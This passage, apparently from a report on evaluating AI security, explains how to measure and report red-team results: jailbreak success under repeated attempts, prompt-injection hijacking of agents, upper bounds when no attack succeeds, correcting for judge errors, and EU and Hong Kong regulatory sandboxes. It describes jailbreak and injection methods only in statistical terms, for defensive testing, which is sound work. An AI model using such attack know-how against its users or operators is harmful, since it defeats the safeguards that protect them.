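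Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the formula fitted repeated attempts to jailbreak language models with any single harmful prompt. The average over all prompts usually rose much more slowly, because a few prompts had a tiny chance of success and took a very large number of attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gives another example. Prompt injections aimed at five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on the first try and 80% on average after 25 tries. Based on the first-try rate, the formula would have predicted almost exactly 100% after 25 tries.

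The remedy is to record successes scenario by scenario. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use such records to predict the results of longer attacks. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes in each scenario. If R(n) is the share of scenarios broken within n attempts, their estimate for a larger number N is:

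R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n/N)^α

The fitted number α is small when many scenarios are almost unbreakable. If 40% of scenarios fell within 100 attempts and α is 0.2, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.63, or 62%. In the researchers' experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for an attacker who tries repeatedly. The method assumes that attempts on the same scenario are independent. It would probably underestimate an attacker who learns from failures, and α must be refitted for every new set of scenarios.

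### When no attack succeeds

Suppose that 300 independent attack messages all fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, so the tester looks for the highest rate that remains plausible. With n attempts, the usual 95% upper bound u is the rate at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, which gives u ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, u is about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a bound of 1% requires 299 attempts and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. These tests are therefore quite informative about common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones. If one failure in 100,000 would be a disaster, the bank needs other evidence, such as a second control that limits the damage.

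The bound also covers only attacks like those in the sample. If all 300 messages were fake invoices, the bound doesn't apply to calendar invitations. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's performance on the exact items tested from its performance on the wider population they represent. The bank's filter always gives the same message the same score, so there is no statistical uncertainty about those 300 messages. The 1% bound applies to the wider population, and it holds only if the testers drew their messages from it at random.

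Related attempts provide less information than independent ones. If the 300 messages are 25 variants of each of 12 templates, variants of the same template will tend to succeed or fail together. The usual adjustment divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 messages provide as much information as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends that the final report use a model that includes the similarity directly.

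An adaptive attacker makes the problem worse, because each message depends on what happened to the previous one. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. Thirty failed campaigns of ten messages each therefore count as 30 trials, which puts the upper bound on the success rate per campaign at 9.5%.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that a system is secure if the attackers were unskilled. Kaur suggests running the same attack against a system known to be weak, as Li and colleagues did to check that MalGuise worked. In Kaur's illustration, the testers' campaigns would beat a weak filter 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that the filter is weak by nine. But if the campaigns would also beat an acceptable filter 85% of the time, a failure would cut those odds by only a third. The success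 rate against an acceptable filter is hard to measure, but even a rough estimate is better than treating every failed attack as equally reassuring.

### How many attempts the bank needs

A result above zero needs an interval too. The bank's limit for the criminal group is 60 successes in 200 campaigns, or 30%. If exactly 60 campaigns succeeded, the 95% interval would be about 24% to 37%, so the true rate could easily be over the limit. If the bank wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 30%, it must allow no more than 48 successes. Either cutoff is defensible, but the bank has to choose one before the test, since a result of 55 would pass with a cutoff of 60 and fail with a cutoff of 48.

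Comparing two versions of a filter takes many more attempts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates against the old and new versions. The number of attempts needed against each is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With the 1.96, the chance of reporting a difference when none exists is at most 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the bank needs about 2,300 attempts on each version. With only 300 on each, it would expect about three successes against the old version and six against the new, and would miss the change more than four times out of five.

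Published tests are often this small. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, has about a 23% chance of detecting that a model's rate of harmful answers has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. For HarmBench, another widely used set with 400 prompts, Kaur's estimate is about 19%. Either set can still put a useful upper bound on one model's rate, which is easier than detecting a change.

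The bank can save work by sending the same attacks to both versions and looking only at those with different results. The saving is largest if the new version catches nothing that the old one missed. If it also misses another 1% of the attacks, about 800 attacks, each sent to both versions, would be enough. The saving shrinks if the new version catches some attacks that the old one missed, because the changes partly cancel out.

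### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Judges make two kinds of error. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. Specificity, c, is the share of failed attacks that it correctly rejects. If t is the true success rate, the observed rate a is:

a = t·s + (1 − t)(1 − c)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reports a success rate of 5%. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. Of 1,000 attempts, about 23 are real successes, and the judge labels about 21 of them correctly. It also labels 3% of the 977 failures, or about 29, as successes. More than half of the reported successes are therefore false positives, despite the judge's high sensitivity and specificity.

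The bank can estimate s and c only by having people check a sample of verdicts, and this sampling adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes it. If the bank had estimated the judge's accuracy from 100 real successes and 200 real failures, the interval around the 2.3% would run from 0 to about 5.2%. Almost all the uncertainty about the judge comes from its specificity, so further checking should concentrate on failed attacks. When successes are rare, it is simpler to have people check all 50 reported successes, which removes the 29 or so mistakes, and then check a sample of the reported failures for successes the judge missed.

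The correction can also fail. With the same judge, an observed rate of 2% would give an estimated true rate below zero, which means only that the judge's errors are too large for the estimate to be useful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge reports no successes at all, its user can't put any limit on the true rate without verdicts from people, because a judge that never recognises a success would also report zero.

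Reusing one correction for two systems is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On a set of biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The bank should therefore check the judge separately on each version of the filter it compares, and on each kind of attacker.

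### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates have to measure the same thing, and both have to be accurate. Published comparisons often do not meet one of these conditions.

One paper reported that its new jailbreaking method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 answers to each harmful prompt and counted as successful if any of them was harmful, while the older method got only one answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers. Because the methods had different numbers of attempts, the figures don't show which was better.

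Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition achieves by itself. They sent unaltered harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study of the same model, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88%. Anyone who reports the best of many attempts should therefore also report the result of sending the unaltered prompts the same number of times.

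The choice of test cases can also make a comparison misleading. That earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the study's ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would get a high attack success rate on those ten prompts without necessarily doing anything wrong.

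Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For the first system, it correctly identifies 76% of successful attacks and mistakes 16% of failed ones for successes, which gives an observed success rate of 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, which gives an observed rate of 60%. The second system looks much weaker, although the two are equally safe.

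*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) shows how much judges differ. The study used eight automated judges from published research to assess 1,040 answers, half from an older Llama model and half from a newer one under the same attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge measured 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, while another measured 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the order. The first judge's difference may be due to chance, but the second's was statistically significant. A person who labelled every answer found little difference between the models, with 4.2% for the older and 5.0% for the newer.

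Most of the disagreement had identifiable causes. The judge that favoured the newer model overlooked many fake news stories and reviews. The judge that favoured the older one often flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from a single researcher, so they are only a reference point. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. They recommend stating the criterion and, for comparisons, checking whether the conclusion holds under a second judge.

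The bank therefore can't rank two suppliers by the success rates in their brochures. It can compare them if it runs the same attackers against both, with the same budget, false alarm rate and definition of success. It can act on a single serious finding without a comparison, because one working attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

### What a success rate leaves out

Two filters with the same success rate may demand very different amounts of work from an attacker. The obvious measure, the average number of messages before the first success, is misleading because it ignores the campaigns that never succeeded. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, includes them. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies it to attacks on AI agents. At each step k, the tester counts the campaigns still running (nₖ) and those that succeed for the first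 time at that step (dₖ), then multiplies:

share not yet successful after step s = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ)

Suppose the testers run ten campaigns of up to ten messages each. One succeeds at the second message, two succeed at the fifth, a mail outage ends one after its third message, and six never succeed. After the second message, 9 of 10 campaigns remain unsuccessful. Eight are still running at the fifth message, and six of those remain unsuccessful after it, so the share still unsuccessful falls to 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. No more succeed after that, so about two-thirds of campaigns would fail even with ten messages. The average for the three successes alone is four messages, which makes the filter look easy to beat. The interrupted campaign counts for as long as it ran, instead of being thrown out or treated as a failure.

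Effort can also be measured in working hours, though these are harder to count than messages. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on Anthropic's first large test. They divided the query logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each participant was active. They chose the block length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey, but note that people may have overstated those hours. A bank that pays its testers by the hour can ask them to keep a timesheet for each campaign.

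An average also hides how severe each attack was. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The theft had a low success rate, but it would do far more damage than the email. Running a malicious script was both easy and serious. The bank should list its successful campaigns by what the attacker could have done next, so that readers don't overlook one that would have cost millions among twenty that were harmless.

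Time to detect is the time from the delivery of a malicious message until a person or system at the bank flags it. An attack that gets past the filter but is removed within five minutes may do no harm. Messages still unflagged when the test ends belong in the calculation as "longer than" values, like the unsuccessful campaigns. For systems that watch for a change in a stream of data, *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) measures this delay together with the time between false alarms. Both are needed because a detector can always react sooner by raising more alarms.

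Time to fix can mislead in the same way. If the bank averages only the weaknesses it has repaired, it leaves out the ones that are hardest to fix, and the figure looks better than it should. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) avoids this by keeping unrepaired flaws in the calculation. It also measures from when a flaw enters the software, which shows how long users were exposed. The bank will want a second measurement, starting when the testers report the weakness, to show how quickly its own staff and the supplier respond.

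### A template for reporting the result

Standard guidance on evaluating AI may not cover simulated attacks. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur also offers a 22-entry form for tests that found nothing.

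The shorter form below also draws on the recommendations of Chouldechova, Wan and their colleagues. The campaign results continue the earlier example in which 35 of 200 campaigns succeeded. The other entries are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace the old filter; limit of 60 successful campaigns in 200, fixed before the test |
| System | Filter version 4.2 with its threshold, sender checks, analysts and automatic deletion |
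| Attacker | Criminal group with limited knowledge; two people and an AI model, six weeks, 1,000 practice queries |
| Unit and definition of success | One campaign of up to ten messages; a believable message with a working link reaches the clerk's inbox |
| Result | 35 of 200 (17.5%; 95% interval 13% to 23%) |
| Result by source | AI-written: 10 of 150 (7%; 4% to 12%). Devised by people: 25 of 50 (50%; 37% to 63%) |
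| Dependence | Two testers devised all 50 of the human campaigns, so the real uncertainty is greater than the interval shows |
| Judge | Mail server's delivery record, then one person who didn't know which messages were attacks; a second person rechecked 50 campaigns and disagreed on two |
| Ordinary phishing | 983 of 1,000 caught (98.3%; 97.3% to 98.9%) |
| False alarms | 0.04% of harmless mail over one week; about 400 a day |
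| Share of alarms that are real | 71%, if 1,000 messages in a million are phishing |
| Effort | 12 campaigns succeeded with the first message; most had not succeeded after ten |
| Severity | All 35 could have exposed a clerk's password; none could have released a payment without a second approval |
| Time to detect | Median of 5 hours after delivery; 11 of the 35 still undetected when the test ended |
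| Time to fix | Three weaknesses fixed after 4, 9 and 20 days; two still open after 30 |
| Not covered | The supplier's computers, phone calls to analysts, and kinds of attack outside the sample |

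## Testing inside a regulatory sandbox

A company can run all the tests described so far without asking a regulator. In a regulatory sandbox, it runs some of them under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered sandboxes for financial technology in the mid-2010s. The EU's AI Act now requires every member state to set up at least one for AI, alone or with other states.

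The bank has little reason to put its phishing filter in a sandbox, since the filter handles the bank's own mail and the bank can test it at any time. The face-checking app is a better candidate because its errors can stop people from opening an account or let a criminal use a deepfake to open one in someone else's name. The bank also wants to know whether it may legally keep customers' videos to improve the detector, which a red team can't determine.

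### From application to exit report

Under the AI Act, a project goes through four stages:

| Stage | What the company and the authority do | Where simulated attacks fit |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The company describes its system and what it wants to learn; the authority decides within three months | The company includes its own results on ordinary cases and known attacks |
| Sandbox plan | Both agree on the aims, conditions, timetable and methods | The plan sets the threat model, number of attempts, pass mark and stop rules |
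| Supervised tests | The company tests; the authority advises and can suspend the work | Testers run adaptive attacks on a copy, retest after repairs, then move to a limited live trial |
| Exit | The authority writes an exit report and, on request, confirms in writing what the company completed | The report gives the attack results, including weaknesses that remain |

The applicant is usually the supplier, because the AI Act offers sandboxes to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. The bank bought its face-checking app, so the supplier would apply, with the bank as a partner. They should run the quick tests first. The supplier can find out in a week whether the detector fails against fakes that are already circulating, without using up a place in the sandbox.

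The sandbox plan can reuse most of the bank's ordinary test plan, but the bank would also have to agree with the authority on who there may read about an unrepaired weakness, how soon the testers must report a serious one, and whether the supplier may update the detector during the test. If the supplier changes the model partway through, the results from before and after the change apply to different systems.

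The plan might provide for 300 attempts with fakes shown on a screen and 300 with videos inserted after the camera, all on a copy of the app. If every inserted video failed and the attempts were independent, the true success rate for inserted videos would probably be below 1%. The live trial measures the false alarm rate. If 5,000 real customers use the app, staff check each rejection, and 50 rejections turn out to be wrong, the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.3%. The copy and the live app must use the same model and threshold.

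Surprise attacks are also harder to run in live trials, because the rules on real-world testing generally require informed consent from the people who take part. If the bank wanted to find out whether unwarned staff would notice a deepfake, it would have to raise this with the authority before agreeing to the plan.

The exit report covers only what the plan covered. Ciarravano and Seferi note in *Cybersecurity Of and Through Regulatory Sandboxes* that sandbox testing is typically targeted rather than comprehensive, and that the regulator and the company set its limits together at the start. A report that finds no serious weakness in the detector may therefore come from a test in which nobody attacked the app around it.

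### What a participant gains

The main benefit of a sandbox is guidance from the authority that will later enforce the rules. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites studies from financial technology suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. These findings provide little evidence about whether sandboxes make products harder to attack.

A participant also gets some protection from fines. Under Article 57, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI* reproduces, authorities may not fine a company for breaking the AI Act in the sandbox if it kept to the plan and followed their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws took part in the supervision and gave guidance. This condition matters more to the bank than the protection under the AI Act, which imposes few duties on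 a system that isn't high-risk. Misusing customers' videos would break data protection law, so the bank should make sure the data protection authority is involved from the start.

The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others. The protection also does not cover criminal law, so testers still need written permission from the owner of every system they attack. If an AI attacker broke into an outsider's server, as happened in the summer of 2026, an agreement with an AI regulator would not be a defence to a hacking charge.

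A company can use the exit report as evidence when it seeks a certificate of conformity, the document that shows a product meets the law's requirements. Assessors must take the report into account favourably, but they still have to make their own assessment, so a supplier that advertises its detector as "sandbox-approved" is claiming more than the report can support.

### The EU rules

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks that extract confidential information. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum attack success rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but most don't exist yet. The October 2026 update of EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European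 Parliament's research service, lists one finished standard, on quality management. Until the others are finished, the company and the authority have to set the thresholds in the sandbox plan themselves.

Articles 57 and 58 of the Act govern the sandboxes. The original deadline for opening them was 2 August 2026. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced plans, and 16 had not. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Some online copies of the Act still show the old date.

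The rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company would have four months to apply, test its biometric system and fix it before the rules took effect. The authority could take three of those months to answer the application.

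Two other changes in the Omnibus affect attack tests. A project that includes a live trial now needs one combined plan instead of two. The AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, may now open a sandbox for systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. Such a sandbox could suit an alert-triage agent sold by the company that built its language model, but the Omnibus excludes some systems, including those used in critical infrastructure.

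Article 59 allows sandbox participants to reuse personal data they collected for another purpose, but only for projects of substantial public interest in areas such as public safety or the resilience of critical infrastructure. The company must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, keep the real data in an isolated environment, and delete it afterwards. A bank's fraud detector might not qualify. Even if it did, the bank couldn't keep the customers' videos in its regression suite, the stored attacks it reruns after every change. It would do better to pay actors and get their permission to keep the recordings.

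A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. Article 60 requires the market surveillance authority to approve the test plan and limits the trial to six months, with one extension of up to six more. This route may suit a company that mainly wants a live trial and doesn't need much guidance.

The European Commission still has to set out the detailed procedure in an implementing act, a set of binding rules made under the main law. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. The EU's data protection supervisor still called it a draft when commenting on it in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026), and Marcelin reported in April that the Commission hadn't adopted any such rules. In July the Omnibus required the rules to also cover the governance of sandboxes and the role of data protection authorities. A company preparing an application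 should therefore check for a final version before relying on the draft.

### Which AI security systems are high-risk

Most AI security systems are not high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act classifies a system by what it is used for, and ordinary cybersecurity isn't on its list of high-risk uses.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing filter or malware scanner in an office | No | Not a listed use |
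| Intrusion detector in a water company's control network | Probably not | It protects against hackers, not directly against physical harm |
| AI that closes a valve when water pressure becomes dangerous | Yes | It exists to prevent physical harm |
| Detector of payment fraud | No | The Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring |
| App that compares a selfie with the customer's ID | Probably not | It only confirms who the customer is, and the customer knowingly takes part |
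| Camera system that picks out faces in a crowd | Yes | It identifies people remotely |
| AI security component in a connected device | Unclear | It depends on whether the component has a safety function |

The second and third rows follow the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, distinguish safety components of critical infrastructure from components used for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result "a narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* classifies biometric identification as high-risk when the person does not actively participate, but not when they participate consciously.

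Connected devices are harder to classify. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports an earlier view that AI-based security components in internet-connected devices are high-risk. The Omnibus has since narrowed the definition of a safety function to preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. A program that stops hackers from opening a smart lock arguably reduces such risks, but it is also cybersecurity. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a company that wants to avoid the stricter rules has a reason to describe its product as cybersecurity only.

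A security system can also matter as part of a larger system. If a company puts a filter in front of a high-risk AI model that ranks job applicants, the filter is one of the defences the model needs to meet Article 15, so an attack test of the filter is also evidence about the whole system.

Systems outside the high-risk category can still join an AI sandbox, which is open to innovative AI systems in general. For many of them, though, the more relevant law is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, including software, and becomes generally applicable in December 2027. It subjects malware scanners, firewalls and intrusion detectors to stricter checks than ordinary software. Article 33 of the Act allows but does not require member states to set up cyber resilience sandboxes, mainly to help small companies, so a supplier's country may not have one.

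Some products are both high-risk under the AI Act and covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. If such a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements, and its declaration of conformity shows this, the authorities also treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The supplier still has to show separately that the system is accurate and robust. Manufacturers of these products can use the AI sandboxes, so one set of attack tests could provide evidence of compliance with both laws. The plan should state which requirement each test addresses, because an evasion could count as a failure of cybersecurity, of robustness, or of both.

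### Security of the sandbox and security testing through it

Ciarravano and Seferi distinguish two things "sandbox security" could mean. Security of the sandbox is the protection of the scheme's data, computers and participants. Security testing through the sandbox uses the scheme to find out whether a product can withstand attacks. A sandbox can do well at one and badly at the other, since an authority might keep its files secure but never ask for a simulated attack.

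The safeguards a sandbox needs depend on what happens in it. Ciarravano and Seferi distinguish between advice, testing in a simulated environment, and real-world testing. The last column of the table shows how their safeguards apply to the bank's app.

| Safeguard | Advice | Virtual testing | Real-world testing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Encrypt the list of unrepaired weaknesses |
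| Operational security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agree on who handles an incident and who can suspend the test |
| Identity and access management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Let only named officials open the attack logs |
| Infrastructure security | No | Yes | Yes | Isolate the copy of the app from the bank's network |
| Safety and facilities security | No | No | Yes | Give wrongly rejected customers another way to open an account |

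An authority that collects attack results from many companies becomes a target itself, because its files could show a criminal how to get past several banks' defences. Ciarravano and Seferi point out that there is no established framework yet for checking whether an authority has the resources to protect such data. The draft implementing act would require authorities to keep their records securely, but it would require safeguards and an incident procedure in the sandbox plan only when "considered necessary and appropriate" to the risks. A company whose plan includes simulated attacks should insist on both, and should give the authority only the information it needs. The authority can judge a result from the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate, without a working copy of the deepfake.

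The AI Act encourages authorities to develop tools that measure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't prescribe any. The Sandbox Configurator, an open-source framework proposed in 2025, would let users choose tests from a shared library and build a test environment with a dashboard of results. Developers could add their own tests as plug-ins. If two countries used the same library, their results would be easier to compare. But suppliers could train their detectors on the published tests. The library would be more useful for attack testing if it also contained programs that adapt their attacks to each new target, and if authorities kept some tests private.

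### Deepfake detection in Hong Kong

Hong Kong has the best-documented use of a regulatory sandbox for an AI security system. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, runs a sandbox for generative AI with Cyberport, a government-owned technology centre. The first group of projects mostly aimed to make AI reliable. HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) describes how banks reduced invented answers by grounding models in factual sources and requiring citations.

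Fraud became more prominent in the second group. In April 2025 the HKMA announced a workshop on deepfake attacks and invited technology firms, digital banks and smaller banks, among others (HKMA, 2025). According to the HKMA, that October it chose 27 projects involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners from more than 60 proposals. The plans for this group included simulated attacks to strengthen defences against deepfake fraud.

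The group's slogan, "A.I. vs A.I.", covers at least two things besides the fight between an AI attacker and an AI defender that it suggests. In Ping An Digital Bank's project, AI looks for fake faces made by other AI. In a Hang Seng Bank project, an AI judge reviews a chatbot's answers before customers see them. Hang Seng's project belongs to the successor scheme, Sandbox++, which the banking regulator runs with the regulators for securities, insurance and pensions, according to *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. Checking a chatbot's answers is useful, but it is an attack test only if someone is trying to make the chatbot and its judge fail together.

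The wider scheme is growing. Cheng (2026), in *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*, reports that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners will test 36 uses of AI, including some to fight fraud. Hang Seng is also trying out AI that checks the documents of companies opening accounts and writes a summary for staff. This system would be a good target for simulated attacks, because a criminal could put a prompt injection in those documents.

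Hang Seng plans to use only public or synthetic data in its two projects. That protects customers but makes the results harder to apply to daily use, for much the same reasons that simulated traffic made the DARPA evaluations misleading. In the first sandbox, the bank used only synthetic cases to test a system that automates part of fraud investigations, and more than 90% of the information the system extracted matched the reference data. That figure measures how accurately the system copied out facts, not how often it would reach the right conclusion about a fraud.

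### What "over 96%" could mean

Two banks announced results on deepfakes in October 2026. HSBC called its trial a success but gave no figures in the statement carried by 信報財經新聞 (*滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例*). Ping An Digital Bank's chief executive said sandbox tests showed "a detection accuracy of over 96%", according to the bank's press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz (*Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort*, 2026).

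The release mentions forged and synthetic faces "across various scenarios", but it doesn't give the number of fakes, explain how the testers made them, or distinguish between fakes shown to a camera and fakes inserted after it. The 96% result would be modest if the supplier had trained its detector on fakes from the same programs, but excellent if independent attackers had adapted their fakes to the detector.

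The false alarm rate is also missing. "Detection accuracy" could mean the share of fakes that the system caught, or the share of all selfies, real and fake, that it classified correctly. Even if it means the second, very different systems could reach 96%. The table shows three invented systems, each tested on 1,000 selfies. The last two columns apply each system's error rates to a million selfies, 220 of them fake.

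| Test set | Fakes caught | Genuine people rejected | Accuracy | Fakes missed per million selfies | Genuine people rejected per million selfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fake, 500 genuine | 99% | 7% | 96% | 2 | About 70,000 |
| 500 fake, 500 genuine | 93% | 1% | 96% | 15 | About 10,000 |
| 100 fake, 900 genuine | 60% | 0% | 96% | 88 | 0 |

The figure of 220 comes from the supplier, OneConnect. 千龙网's *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试，以“AI对抗AI”提升反深度伪造能力* (2026), on a Beijing news site, reports that customers in mainland China have used OneConnect's technology more than 90 million times and that it has blocked over 20,000 attacks. That is about 220 blocked attacks per million uses. The true attack rate also includes any attacks the technology missed, and it may be different in Hong Kong, but fakes are clearly rare enough for the false alarm rate to matter a great deal.

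The 96% figure comes from the bank, and the release names no outside tester. OneConnect, which built the system, and the bank, which reported its success, both belong to the Ping An group. Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, also attributes the figure to Ping An. The HKMA's involvement makes it likely that a real test took place, but it doesn't mean that the regulator chose the fakes, checked the count or endorsed the number.

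OneConnect advertises a detection rate of over 99% for its platform. If both numbers are detection rates, the system missed up to four times as many fakes in the sandbox as the advertisement would suggest, which would be useful for a buyer to know. But the two tests may have used different fakes and different definitions. The detector's accuracy affects many people, since OneConnect expects projects with two local banks to cover over 70% of Hong Kong's retail banking customers. A fake that gets past one widely used detector could work at several banks.

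None of this shows that the system is bad. A serious sandbox test would already have produced error rates and results for each type of fake, so a bank considering the system should ask Ping An or OneConnect for those results, both error rates at the same threshold, and the test set.

### Spain, Singapore and the UK

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. In December 2025, AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, drew on that experience to publish guides to complying with the AI Act, which other companies can use without entering the sandbox. Marcelin's account includes no results from simulated attacks, so Spain's example is stronger evidence that a sandbox can help with compliance than that it can find weaknesses.

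Ciarravano and Seferi report no attack tests through the schemes they describe in Singapore and the UK. Singapore's financial regulator lets companies try new services on a live market within agreed limits, and may relax some rules during the trial. Companies must comply fully once they leave. The UK has separate sandboxes for finance, energy, privacy and AI in medical devices. The privacy regulator promises to protect the data that participants give it, but this concerns the security of the sandbox itself. They do mention one security test elsewhere, in a Massachusetts programme where companies can have a medical device checked for cyber vulnerabilities, with tools and advice from MITRE.

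Little has been published about attack tests in these schemes, though companies may have run some without publishing them. Anyone who cites a sandbox as proof that a product resists attacks should be able to identify the test that showed it.

### Is a sandbox a good place for attack tests?

A sandbox is most useful when the test needs something only a regulator can provide, such as agreement on how to use customers' data or how to treat people the system wrongly rejects. A company that only wants to know whether its detector can be fooled will usually get an answer sooner by hiring a red team. According to a World Bank report cited by Marcelin, paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits of a sandbox.

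Places are also scarce. Hong Kong's second group had room for fewer than half of the proposals, and Spain took 12 systems. Supporters can fairly say that the lessons reach many more companies than take part. AESIA has published guides, and Hong Kong's regulator is following up the first group's work by developing Project Noor, a toolkit for explaining AI decisions, with the Bank for International Settlements and others (HKMA, 2025). But attack results are harder to share. A guide can explain how to test a face-checking app, but it can't describe a weakness that several banks haven't repaired yet.

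The time limit is a more basic problem for attack tests than for most other tests. Hong Kong's second group took about a year from selection to the banks' announcements, long enough for attackers to acquire new tools. EU sandboxes are for systems that aren't yet on the market, so supervision normally ends just when real attackers can first target the system. Authorities can extend a project, but they can't keep it in the sandbox for the life of the product. The company has to continue testing after release, and the exit report should name the attacks to rerun.

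Some regulators may not know enough to judge an attack test. Marcelin warns that some national authorities will have far fewer resources than others. An official who doesn't know the difference between a fixed list of attacks and an adaptive attacker might accept "over 96%" without asking what it means. To share expertise, countries can run joint sandboxes, the Commission may provide technical support and tools, and an authority can bring in outside laboratories. The authority doesn't have to carry out the attacks itself, but it does need to know enough to choose a good red team and question its report. It should also approve the choice of team, because a company that picks its own attackers may pick lenient ones.

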